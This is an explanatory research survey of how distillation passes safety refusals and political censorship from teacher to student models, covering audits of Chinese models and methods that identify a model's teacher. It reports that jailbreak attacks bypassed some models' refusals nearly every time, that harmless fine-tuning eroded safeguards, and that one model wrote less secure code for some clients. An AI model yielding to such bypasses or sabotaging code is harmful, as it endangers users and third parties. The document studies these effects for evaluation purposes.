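About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful answers close to the limit of what is safe, rather than plain refusals. Removing these answers reduced the harm and in some cases reversed it. The students may have learned to engage with dangerous requests without learning where the teacher would stop.

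Refusals can pass from teacher to student when developers design the distillation for that purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless test instructions. Students became safer through on-policy distillation from this teacher, but did not over-refuse harmless requests as it did.

### Whether safeguards survive distillation

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as developing bioweapons or carrying out cyberattacks, but it reports no test of this. The rule supports the statement as it applies to Claude's refusals. By Anthropic's account, the companies it accuses mainly sought agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Claude rarely refuses ordinary prompts on these subjects, and the companies would have had its text but not its full probabilities.

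Some safeguards are also separate from the model, so a student cannot acquire them by imitating the model's answers. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the public versions of closed US models have system-level safeguards, which evaluators switched off to compare cyber skills.

Distillation on harmless data can weaken refusals that the student already had. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a Llama model on harmless answers from a medical model. They found that the trained model gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for its weakly guarded teacher and 46% for the Llama model before training. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning about demographic differences but not the limits that kept the teacher's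 answers safe.

The teacher may cause little of this loss. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three students on harmless instructions, using both the original answers and the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. They also fine-tuned the same students on the original answers alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety benchmarks.

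| Student and benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

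In four of the six rows, the distilled student was within about 2 points of the one trained without a teacher, so fine-tuning alone seems to explain most of the damage there. On HarmBench, distillation made the Llama and Gemma students noticeably worse than fine-tuning alone did. The students in the last column, trained without the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, kept more of their refusals but improved less at following instructions.

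A model that doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards may still have some, because its developer can add its own. DeepSeek is one of the companies Anthropic accuses, yet its V4-Pro model refused every direct harmful request in *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the research group FAR.AI. Attacks designed to get around those refusals succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, which answered 94% of malicious requests when evaluators used a common method of bypassing refusals, compared with 8% for US models.

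Another accused company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In tests by British and US government institutes, the model helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Weak safeguards do not show that a model learned from Claude, because its developers may just have put less effort into safety training. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from a Chinese developer that Anthropic's statement does not name, also assists with cyber exploits and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than US models.

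None of these experiments directly tests Anthropic's statement. That would require training two copies of the same base model, one on Claude's coding answers and the other on those of a control teacher that refuses less often, then comparing how often the two students refuse harmful requests. The result is hard to predict because Claude's coding answers might pass on a general caution even if they contain no refusals. It is also unknown how far a developer's later safety training would make up for whatever the student failed to inherit.

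## Audits of released models for political censorship

Auditors test a finished model from the outside, usually without access to its training data or to a comparison version trained by a control teacher. They can show that the model follows a political line, but it is harder for them to establish where that line came from. Most audits of political censorship concern Chinese models, including R1 and models distilled from it.

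### Separating one developer's line from common refusals

A refusal shows a developer's political line only if other developers' models answer the same question. Naseh and colleagues therefore built their test set by elimination:

1. They drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects, using 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that the news organisation China Digital Times had archived.
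2. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write another 1,164.
3. They put the questions to three comparison models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and discarded any question that at least one of them flagged as unsafe or harmful.
4. They gave the rest to R1 and kept those it censored.

This left 10,030 English prompts, about 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning on all of them. It gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of the prompts, such as a statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and refused the other 2.7%. A search for refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the censorship.

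All three comparison models come from American companies. If American developers shared a political restriction, this method would treat it as an ordinary safety refusal and discard the prompts that triggered it. The method can therefore find only restrictions that OpenAI and Meta do not share.

### R1's students and DeepSeek-V3

Naseh and colleagues then gave the 10,030 prompts to other models. The students censored almost none of them.

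| Model | Prompts censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| R1 student, Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.26% |
| R1 student, Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29% |
| R1 student, Qwen, 14 billion | 0.29% |
| R1 student, Qwen, 32 billion | 0.30% |
| R1 student, Llama, 8 billion | 0.25% |
| R1 student, Llama, 70 billion | 0.15% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

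Even the highest rate among the students amounts to only about 30 prompts, most of them about Tiananmen Square. The students usually wrote some reasoning before they refused or gave a stock answer, while R1 wrote none.

QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 prompts, again mostly about Tiananmen Square. The Qwen students' few refusals could therefore come from their base models, for which Naseh and colleagues reported no results.

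Some later papers misreport these results, which show a high censorship rate in R1 but not in its students. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 benchmark study of Taiwan's sovereignty, cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) write that the Qwen students had a much higher censorship rate than their own study found in R1.

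### The Taiwan experiment

Naseh and colleagues also tested whether a student can learn this kind of censorship from text. They added up to 30 questions about Taiwan, with R1's stock answers, to an existing set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes. They then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. A model trained with 30 censored examples censored its answers to 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%), and one trained with 10 censored 82%.

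The wording of the answers mattered more than the choice of questions. Ten questions chosen to cover different aspects of Taiwan produced a rate of 84.5%, close to the 82% for ten random questions. Replacing all ten answers with the same refusal raised the rate to 98.5%, perhaps because one repeated sentence is easier to learn than ten different ones.

Benchmark scores gave little sign of the change. The table compares students trained with and without the censored examples.

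| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference between 16.7% and 20% is one question. The MATH 500 score fell by about 3 points, but the drop was as large with one censored example as with 30, so the amount of censorship does not seem to be the cause.

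As the number of Taiwan examples rose, the student censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects. It also more often answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without writing any reasoning. It had apparently learned to skip reasoning, as R1 does when it censors, and sometimes did so where there was nothing to censor.

### How the two results fit together

A few examples can therefore pass on political censorship, yet DeepSeek's student models acquired hardly any. The simplest explanation is that their training data contained few censored answers. In the experiment, thirty censored examples made up 2.9% of the training mixture. The same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be about 23,000 answers on one subject, which is unlikely in a dataset of mostly reasoning problems. The researchers never varied the number of ordinary examples, so it is unclear whether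 the share or the absolute number matters more.

The timing of R1's training may also have contributed. DeepSeek took the reasoning samples from an intermediate checkpoint, and if it added much of the censorship later, even answers to political questions might have contained little of it. V3's lower rate suggests that R1 acquired much of its censorship in its own later training. However, V3 would probably score lower than R1 on these prompts anyway, because R1's behaviour determined which prompts were in the set.

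Both explanations are consistent with the experiments on triggered refusals, where students did not acquire a teacher's refusals from text that contained none. They also suggest that the low rates come from DeepSeek's choice of data. Another developer who distilled R1 on general questions, including some about Chinese politics, could produce a heavily censored student.

### What the audit could have missed

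Because the prompts were selected based on R1's behaviour, R1's own censorship rate on them is meaningless. To measure it more fairly, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

Selecting prompts that R1 censors makes it easier to detect censorship that a student inherited from R1. But the test misses any subject that a student censors and R1 does not, including restrictions that a Qwen student might have acquired from Alibaba.

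The students also received the prompts only in English. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Using Chinese instead of English made little difference for R1, but it can matter a great deal for other models. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the research project SpeechMap found that Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English and inconsistent in Finnish.

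The same article describes a test by the company Interpretic AI in which a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, censored its answers to 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Another language model judged the answers, and Interpretic has an interest in the result because it publishes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed. Still, the test shows that a student with a Qwen base could censor heavily in Chinese without having learned it from R1. An audit in Chinese would therefore need to test the base model as well as the student.

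Pan and Xu, who wrote the questions that Interpretic used, compared models from Chinese and other developers. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), they found that the Chinese models refused sensitive questions more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between the Chinese models and the others, so the language of the prompt alone does not explain the censorship.

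### Omission and slant

Refusals and stock answers are fairly easy to count, but answers that leave something out or present it favourably are harder to detect. The China Media Project argues that Chinese state propaganda is less about censorship than about "guiding public opinion", so a model can follow the official line without refusing anything.

Qiu and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing R1's written reasoning with its final answer. Through DeepSeek's own service, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that the Chinese authorities had censored in the press. For each, they calculated a relevance score:

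relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic's name and the answer contains one of them, the score is 25. A score of 0 means R1 reasoned about the topic but left it out of the answer.

R1 gave an error message or an empty reply for 12 topics (1.9%), and another 72 (about 11%) scored 0. Neither happened with any of 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics. But even if 11% of all topics scored 0 regardless of politics, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that none of the 20 did. An answer can also score 0 if it discusses the topic in other words.

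To find subtler omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. On general social and political topics, R1's actual answers used "government" less often than V3's for 77 topics and more often for 29. They used "innovation", a word common in the Communist Party's newspaper, more often for 49 topics and less often for 17.

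This comparison is weaker evidence because V3 received only the reasoning and may have reviewed it instead of answering the original question. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which would be natural in a review. V3 also censors some political questions, so it is not a neutral standard.

The two audits of R1 seem to reach different conclusions about how much it censors, partly because they use different measures. Qiu and colleagues would not count a stock answer about Taiwan as dropping the topic, because it mentions Taiwan. But R1 wrote reasoning on nearly all the topics they tested, whereas Naseh and colleagues found that it skipped reasoning when it censored. This difference in reasoning might come from the wording of the prompts or from the service that ran the model.

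Later audits also found slant in the answers models did give. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the models gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases and otherwise repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer.

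Counting refusals may also become less informative over time. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes 21,708 trials of nine models that process images and text. From one generation to the next, the models refused less often and framed their answers to match the state's position more often, mainly with prompts in Chinese, so an auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that they were becoming more open.

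R1's students could therefore be more slanted than their rates of 0.15% to 0.30% suggest. A better test would compare the content of each student's answers with that of its base model's answers.

### Evaluations by the US government

CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, measures slant by checking answers against a list of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Its first comparison, published in September 2025, tested DeepSeek's R1, the later version R1-0528, and DeepSeek-V3.1 against four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the other four did.

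In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* extended the tests to a Moonshot model, used a larger set of questions, and compared answers across languages. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and about 7% in English, with little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. If a model distilled from R1 behaved like Kimi, an audit in English would miss most of its political slant.

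Naseh and colleagues' audit chose its questions by R1's answers and counted only refusals and stock replies. CAISI's evaluations avoid both weaknesses. However, the score depends on which talking points CAISI included, and CAISI was not politically neutral. The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The results also concern models from Chinese developers, so they do not show what a student model built elsewhere would inherit.

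### An American student of a Chinese teacher

The American company CTGT tested that question directly in July 2026. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, describe how they trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on financial answers written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then measured censorship with 76 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a question on a sensitive Chinese subject and a matched control question:

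censorship gap = censorship score on sensitive questions − censorship score on control questions

A model that is evasive about everything would score high on both kinds of question, with a small gap between the scores. Measuring this gap is another way to distinguish a political line from general caution without a set of comparison models.

Four AI judges scored the answers. The DeepSeek teacher had a gap of 45 points, while the students stayed at the level of the original gpt-oss models. The financial training improved the students' financial reasoning, but a student trained on its own model's answers improved just as much, so the gain did not require the Chinese teacher.

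CTGT thought some censorship might pass to the students through subliminal learning, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The absence of any effect is consistent with the results for R1's students, since financial questions would rarely lead the teacher to censor anything. It is weak evidence about students trained on news, history or general conversation. CTGT also publishes one of the financial models, so it benefits from a finding that such models are safe to use.

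CTGT found no transfer of censorship at all, but some press coverage gave the opposite impression. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship leaks into American AI"; Staunstrup, 2026) says that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its silence. It adds only that the censorship did not always transfer fully.

Many Western products use the weights of Chinese models directly, which creates a different risk from distillation. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Qwen, which Airbnb and Uber use, contains censorship and narratives favourable to China. These findings concern Qwen as Alibaba released it, so a company's customised version might behave differently.

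### Political lines of other developers

There is less evidence on developers outside China, but an Indian case suggests that adapting a model can introduce new political censorship. Soon after R1's release, the Indian technology company Ola appeared to adapt it for its own service. According to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025), Ola's version answered questions about China that R1 refused, but refused questions critical of Narendra Modi's government, saying that the subject was beyond its abilities. If the model came from R1, Ola's changes introduced these refusals, which an auditor who asked only about China would have missed.

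A model can also repeat a government's position without being instructed to by its developer. Staunstrup recalls that American lawmakers complained in 2023 and 2024 about Google's Gemini. When asked in Mandarin about abuses in Xinjiang or the protests of 2022, it did not answer or repeated Beijing's position. Experts attributed this to the training data rather than to a decision by Google. Chinese text on these subjects has already passed through state censorship, so a model could learn the official position just from training on text from the web.

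A similar example involves Russian propaganda. StopFake describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's position or contained misleading details. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to build in Russian propaganda only for Russian speakers, so the propaganda more likely came from Russian training text than from company policy.

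A model's political line is therefore weak evidence of which teacher it was distilled from. An absence of censorship does not rule out R1 either, since models distilled from R1 show hardly any. Statistical tests of a model's writing are better suited to identifying its teacher.

### The House chairs' report

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April and covered the models' origins, training and possible unauthorised distillation. Its main examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

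Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer, so spending records would not show how much they rely on these models.

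In the foreword to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in full, the chairmen warn that companies can rename a model and build it into further products. They write that each product keeps "the original model's training and behavior" but does not reveal where the model came from. For example, Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts from the report.

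A product that uses Qwen's weights may keep some of Qwen's censorship, but further training can remove much of it. Interpretic's modified Qwen censored its answers to 4 of 113 sensitive questions, compared with 98 for the original. Censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues found none when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects, so a model that summarises support calls might never show any censorship it has inherited.

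Political bias could also affect work that is not openly political. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a separate test in which the company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for different clients. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the versions for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in an earlier trial, and could not tell whether the difference was deliberate. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model.

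The chairmen's report accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models by using fraudulent accounts to collect their outputs. If this is true, an American product that uses Chinese weights could still have learned some of its behaviour from an American model, so the base model's nationality would not be enough to explain the product's political answers.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work. To show what a customised model has kept from its Chinese base model, an evaluation would have to ask both models the same questions in Chinese and English.

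## Statistical tests that name a model's likely teacher

A student model picks up its teacher's patterns of wording, grammar and reasoning, and several research groups have built tests that use these patterns to identify the teacher. The tests rely on traces that distillation leaves by itself, whereas watermarks must be added in advance by the teacher's developer, and weight comparisons detect whether one model's weights were derived from another's. The tests choose from a list of candidate teachers, so they cannot identify a teacher that isn't on it.

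### Models that give another model's name

The name a model gives when asked who made it is the weakest clue, because models often get it wrong. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI, and some named different developers depending on the prompt. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

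Distillation could explain these mistakes, since a teacher's answers may include its own name. Ordinary web text could also explain them. It already contains many answers from OpenAI's models, and people post conversations with ChatGPT and Claude online, so a model trained on those pages may learn that "ChatGPT" is a common answer to the question. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a related mistake, in which a model refers users to another company's services or documentation. Under both explanations, the best-known developers should come up most often, because they make the most attractive teachers and appear most often on the web.

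A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled from another model. Its developer can add a few training examples that teach it that name, or replace the teacher's name in the training data.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

One obvious test is to show the student some text from each candidate teacher and check which text it finds most probable. This works poorly because some teachers write text that any model can predict easily. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, an earlier relative of the student that has not learned from the teacher. The best choice is the student's own base model. The test has five steps:

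1. Choose the candidate teachers and about 200 public questions, which need not be the ones used in the distillation.
2. Have every candidate answer every question, and cut each answer off at 2,048 tokens.
3. Compute the student's average loss per token on each answer. The loss is low if the student finds the answer probable.
4. Compute the reference model's loss on the same answers.
5. Subtract one from the other and average over the questions:

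score of a candidate = reference model's loss − student's loss

The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. The investigator needs only text from the candidates, but must compute probabilities for the student and the reference model, which usually requires their weights.

Here is an example with invented losses for three candidates.

| Candidate | Reference model's loss | Student's loss | Score |
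|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.08 |

A is the likely teacher, because the student's loss is furthest below the reference model's on A's answers. The student's losses alone would suggest B, since they are lowest on B's answers, but the reference model could also predict those answers easily. A's score of 0.20 means that the student typically gives each of A's tokens e^0.20 ≈ 1.22 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The other scores are also positive, because learning from A helps the student predict similar text by other models. A positive score is evidence of distillation only if it clearly exceeds the others.

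Rawat and colleagues first tried the test on students they had trained themselves. They distilled four small base models from three teachers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using two sets of mathematics questions. They kept the 19 students that had improved on their base models and added a fourth candidate teacher, a Gemma model that had not been used to train any of them. The test identified the right teacher for all 19, and did so again with programming questions. Using the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 19, fewer than guessing would. For one student, the test needed only 32 training examples.

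The test also correctly identified the teacher of seven real models whose training data the researchers did not control. It picked R1 from ten candidates for each of R1's six official students and for s1.1-32B, which outside researchers had trained on R1's answers. But identifying a teacher does not show which of its behaviours the student inherited. R1's six official students show clear statistical traces of R1, yet they censor almost nothing that R1 censors.

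When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, the test's accuracy on the real models fell from 100% to zero. The final answers made up about 6% of R1's text, and the student models had learned mostly from the reasoning. The other candidate teachers apparently kept their reasoning, which would put R1 at a disadvantage. An investigator who compared a closed teacher with open ones would face the same imbalance. OpenAI, for example, shows outsiders only a summary of o1's reasoning. The test is therefore least reliable for closed teachers, whose developers are most likely to complain of unauthorised distillation.

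Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make the test less reliable. In one experiment, a specialised prompt changed the Llama teacher's style, and the test identified Llama as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers to imitate raised this to three.

### Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher

One candidate always has the highest score, even if the true teacher is not on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore conclude that distillation took place, and name a teacher, only if the margin between the two highest scores exceeds a threshold. In the invented example, the margin is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

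Each student was tested with two sets of questions, once with its teacher among the candidates and once without. A threshold of 0.067 gave the right decision in 85.5% of the 76 trials with controlled students. It was right in only 53.6% of the 28 trials with real models, where always giving the same answer would have been right in 50%.

Accuracy on the real models rose to 92.9% when the researchers set the threshold using six of them and tested it on the seventh. But all seven had the same teacher, and an investigator will rarely have other known students of the suspected teacher to compare. One of the thresholds set from six models was 0.176, so the margin of 0.12 in the example would count as distillation under the first threshold but not under this one.

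Rawat and colleagues reach a final verdict only if the margin exceeds the threshold by more than chance would explain on both sets of questions, and both sets point to the same teacher. The table shows the results for the controlled students with a threshold derived only from students of other teachers.

| True teacher | Students detected | Wrong model named once the teacher was removed |
|---|---|---|
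| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out long reasoning and leave a strong trace in their students. Llama does not write out long reasoning, and its trace is usually too weak to cross the threshold. Including Llama's students when setting the threshold lowers it, which causes false alarms for students of the other two teachers. Setting the threshold partly from other students of the same teacher produced no false alarms among the 19.

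### How much a positive result should change an investigator's mind

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a positive result supports the claim that one of the candidates is the teacher:

likelihood ratio = chance of a positive result if a candidate is the teacher / chance of a positive result if none is

likelihood ratio = (13/19) / (5/19) = 2.6

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that one of the candidates taught the model. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A positive result multiplies them by 2.6, giving 0.65, which is a probability of 0.65 / 1.65, or about 39%, so it is still more likely that none of the candidates was the teacher. An investigator who started at 50% because of other evidence would end at 72% after the same result. A negative result multiplies the odds by (6/19) / (14/19) = 0.43, which would lower the 20% to about 10%.

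The sample is very small, with 19 students of only three teachers, and four of the five false alarms involved the same teacher. Two false alarms instead of five would give a ratio of 6.5 and raise the 20% to 62%, while eight would give a ratio of 1.6 and raise it to 29%.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a much lower ratio in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They ran the same test on 19 students of their own, built from the same base models and teachers. The test detected 11 of them and produced 10 false alarms when the removed teacher was unfamiliar. That ratio of 1.1 would raise a 20% probability only to about 22%. The group was comparing the test with a rival method it had developed, but the gap between the two sets of results still shows how uncertain the figure of 2.6 is.

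### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the test to models whose developers have not fully disclosed how they trained them. The table shows which candidate teachers ranked highest.

| Model tested | Reference model | Highest-ranked candidates |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |
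| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

The evidence is strongest for QwQ-32B. R1 came first on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate, and the reference model was only four months older than the model tested. The dates also fit, since Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, then like R1's official students, it acquired little of R1's censorship.

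For R1, the reference was a much older DeepSeek model, so anything DeepSeek's models learned in between could affect the scores, including text on the web written by OpenAI's models. R1's resemblance to o1 could therefore come from deliberate distillation or from ordinary pretraining.

A second test relies on a peculiarity of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which often use characters outside the basic English set, such as the bullet point "•". Rawat and colleagues scored o1's answers twice, once as written and once with each special character replaced by a numerical code. A student of o1 should favour the original version. For four students they had trained on o1's answers, the two scores differed by 0.057 to 0.073. The difference was near zero for most models with no known link to o1, but it reached 0.037 for one Gemma model.

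R1's gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the known students. It seems unlikely that R1 learned from o1 so much more thoroughly than models trained directly on o1's answers. The age of the reference model may account for part of the gap, since the control models had much closer references. Rawat and colleagues treat this second test as a cue, not as standalone evidence.

The test is less reliable without a good reference model, as with GPT-OSS. OpenAI has released no close predecessor of it, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a far older model. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored highest, but both may have been trained on outputs from o1, which is itself a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. Because OpenAI does not reveal o1's full reasoning, o1's score may be too low. The test could therefore have picked out two models trained on o1's outputs instead of o1 itself. Rawat and colleagues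 included GPT-OSS mainly to illustrate this problem and call the conclusion highly uncertain.

The choice of reference model can matter even within one model family. For a Llama model taught by GPT-OSS, the test succeeded when the reference was an instruction-tuned Llama model but failed with Llama models without instruction tuning. Both kinds of reference worked for a student taught by Llama-3.3-70B.

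The researchers call their findings on all three models a preliminary exploration that cannot support definitive conclusions. One researcher works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

### Grammatical patterns in a student's text

Text alone can contain useful clues, even when an investigator has no reference model and no access to the student's probabilities. Llama-3.3-70B used numbered step headings in all 200 of the answers that Rawat and colleagues checked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. But a developer can remove such obvious habits by changing the prompt.

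Grammar may be harder to disguise. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, distilled five teachers into GPT-2 for tasks such as summarising articles and answering questions. Comparing a student's text with each teacher's for similarity was barely better than chance at identifying the teacher. The researchers then replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and looked for common sequences of four. A classifier trained on the teachers' sequences identified the right teacher for 51% to 71% of the students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on the words themselves did worse on six of the seven tasks, though often only slightly.

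Jang and colleagues developed this idea into a method called SCOUT, published in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. Have the student and all the candidates answer the same questions, and keep the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
2. Replace words with parts of speech and count every sequence of three to five. "Let me start", for example, becomes verb, pronoun, verb, a pattern typical of Qwen3-8B.
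3. Average each candidate's counts to form its profile, and drop the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance from the student's answers to each profile.
5. Compare this with the distances of the other candidates from the same profile:

calibrated distance = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

The candidate with the lowest calibrated distance is the likely teacher. Suppose a student is at a distance of 0.40 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.60 from A and 0.38 from B, with a spread of 0.10 in both cases. The calibrated distances are −2.0 for A and −0.3 for B. The student is nearer to B, but so are the other candidates on average. Its closeness to A is much more unusual, so A is the likely teacher. This correction serves the same purpose as the reference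 model in the earlier test, but it doesn't require an earlier version of the student.

SCOUT's main test used 12 models that various groups had built by further training two of R1's official students. Ten of the 12 were not trained on any more of R1's text after the original distillation. The table shows how many of the 12 each method attributed to R1, using two sets of questions of each kind.

| Method | Mathematics questions | Conversation questions |
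|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Reference-based test, with the model before distillation as reference | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference-based test, with R1's student as reference | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

SCOUT also correctly found no link to R1 in the two base models from before the distillation. The third row shows how the reference-based test fails when its reference has already learned from the teacher, because the subtraction removes the difference that the test is meant to measure. An investigator could easily choose such a reference by mistake for a model whose history is unknown.

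The conversation results depend heavily on how many sequences the third step drops. On one of the two sets of conversation questions, SCOUT attributed all 12 models to R1 when it dropped 10% or 15% of the sequences, but only one of the 12 when it dropped none or 25%. The mathematics results did not change with the percentage dropped. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout, and nobody has yet shown that this figure works for other models and subjects.

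SCOUT can also return no teacher. It detected 18 of the 19 controlled students trained on mathematics and 15 of the 19 trained on conversation, with no false alarms in either group once the teacher was removed. It did better than the reference-based test, but zero false alarms in 19 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio for the mathematics students would be about 6.5, so a detection would raise a 20% probability to 62%. When 25% of the sequences were dropped, false alarms rose to at least 13 among the 19 mathematics students.

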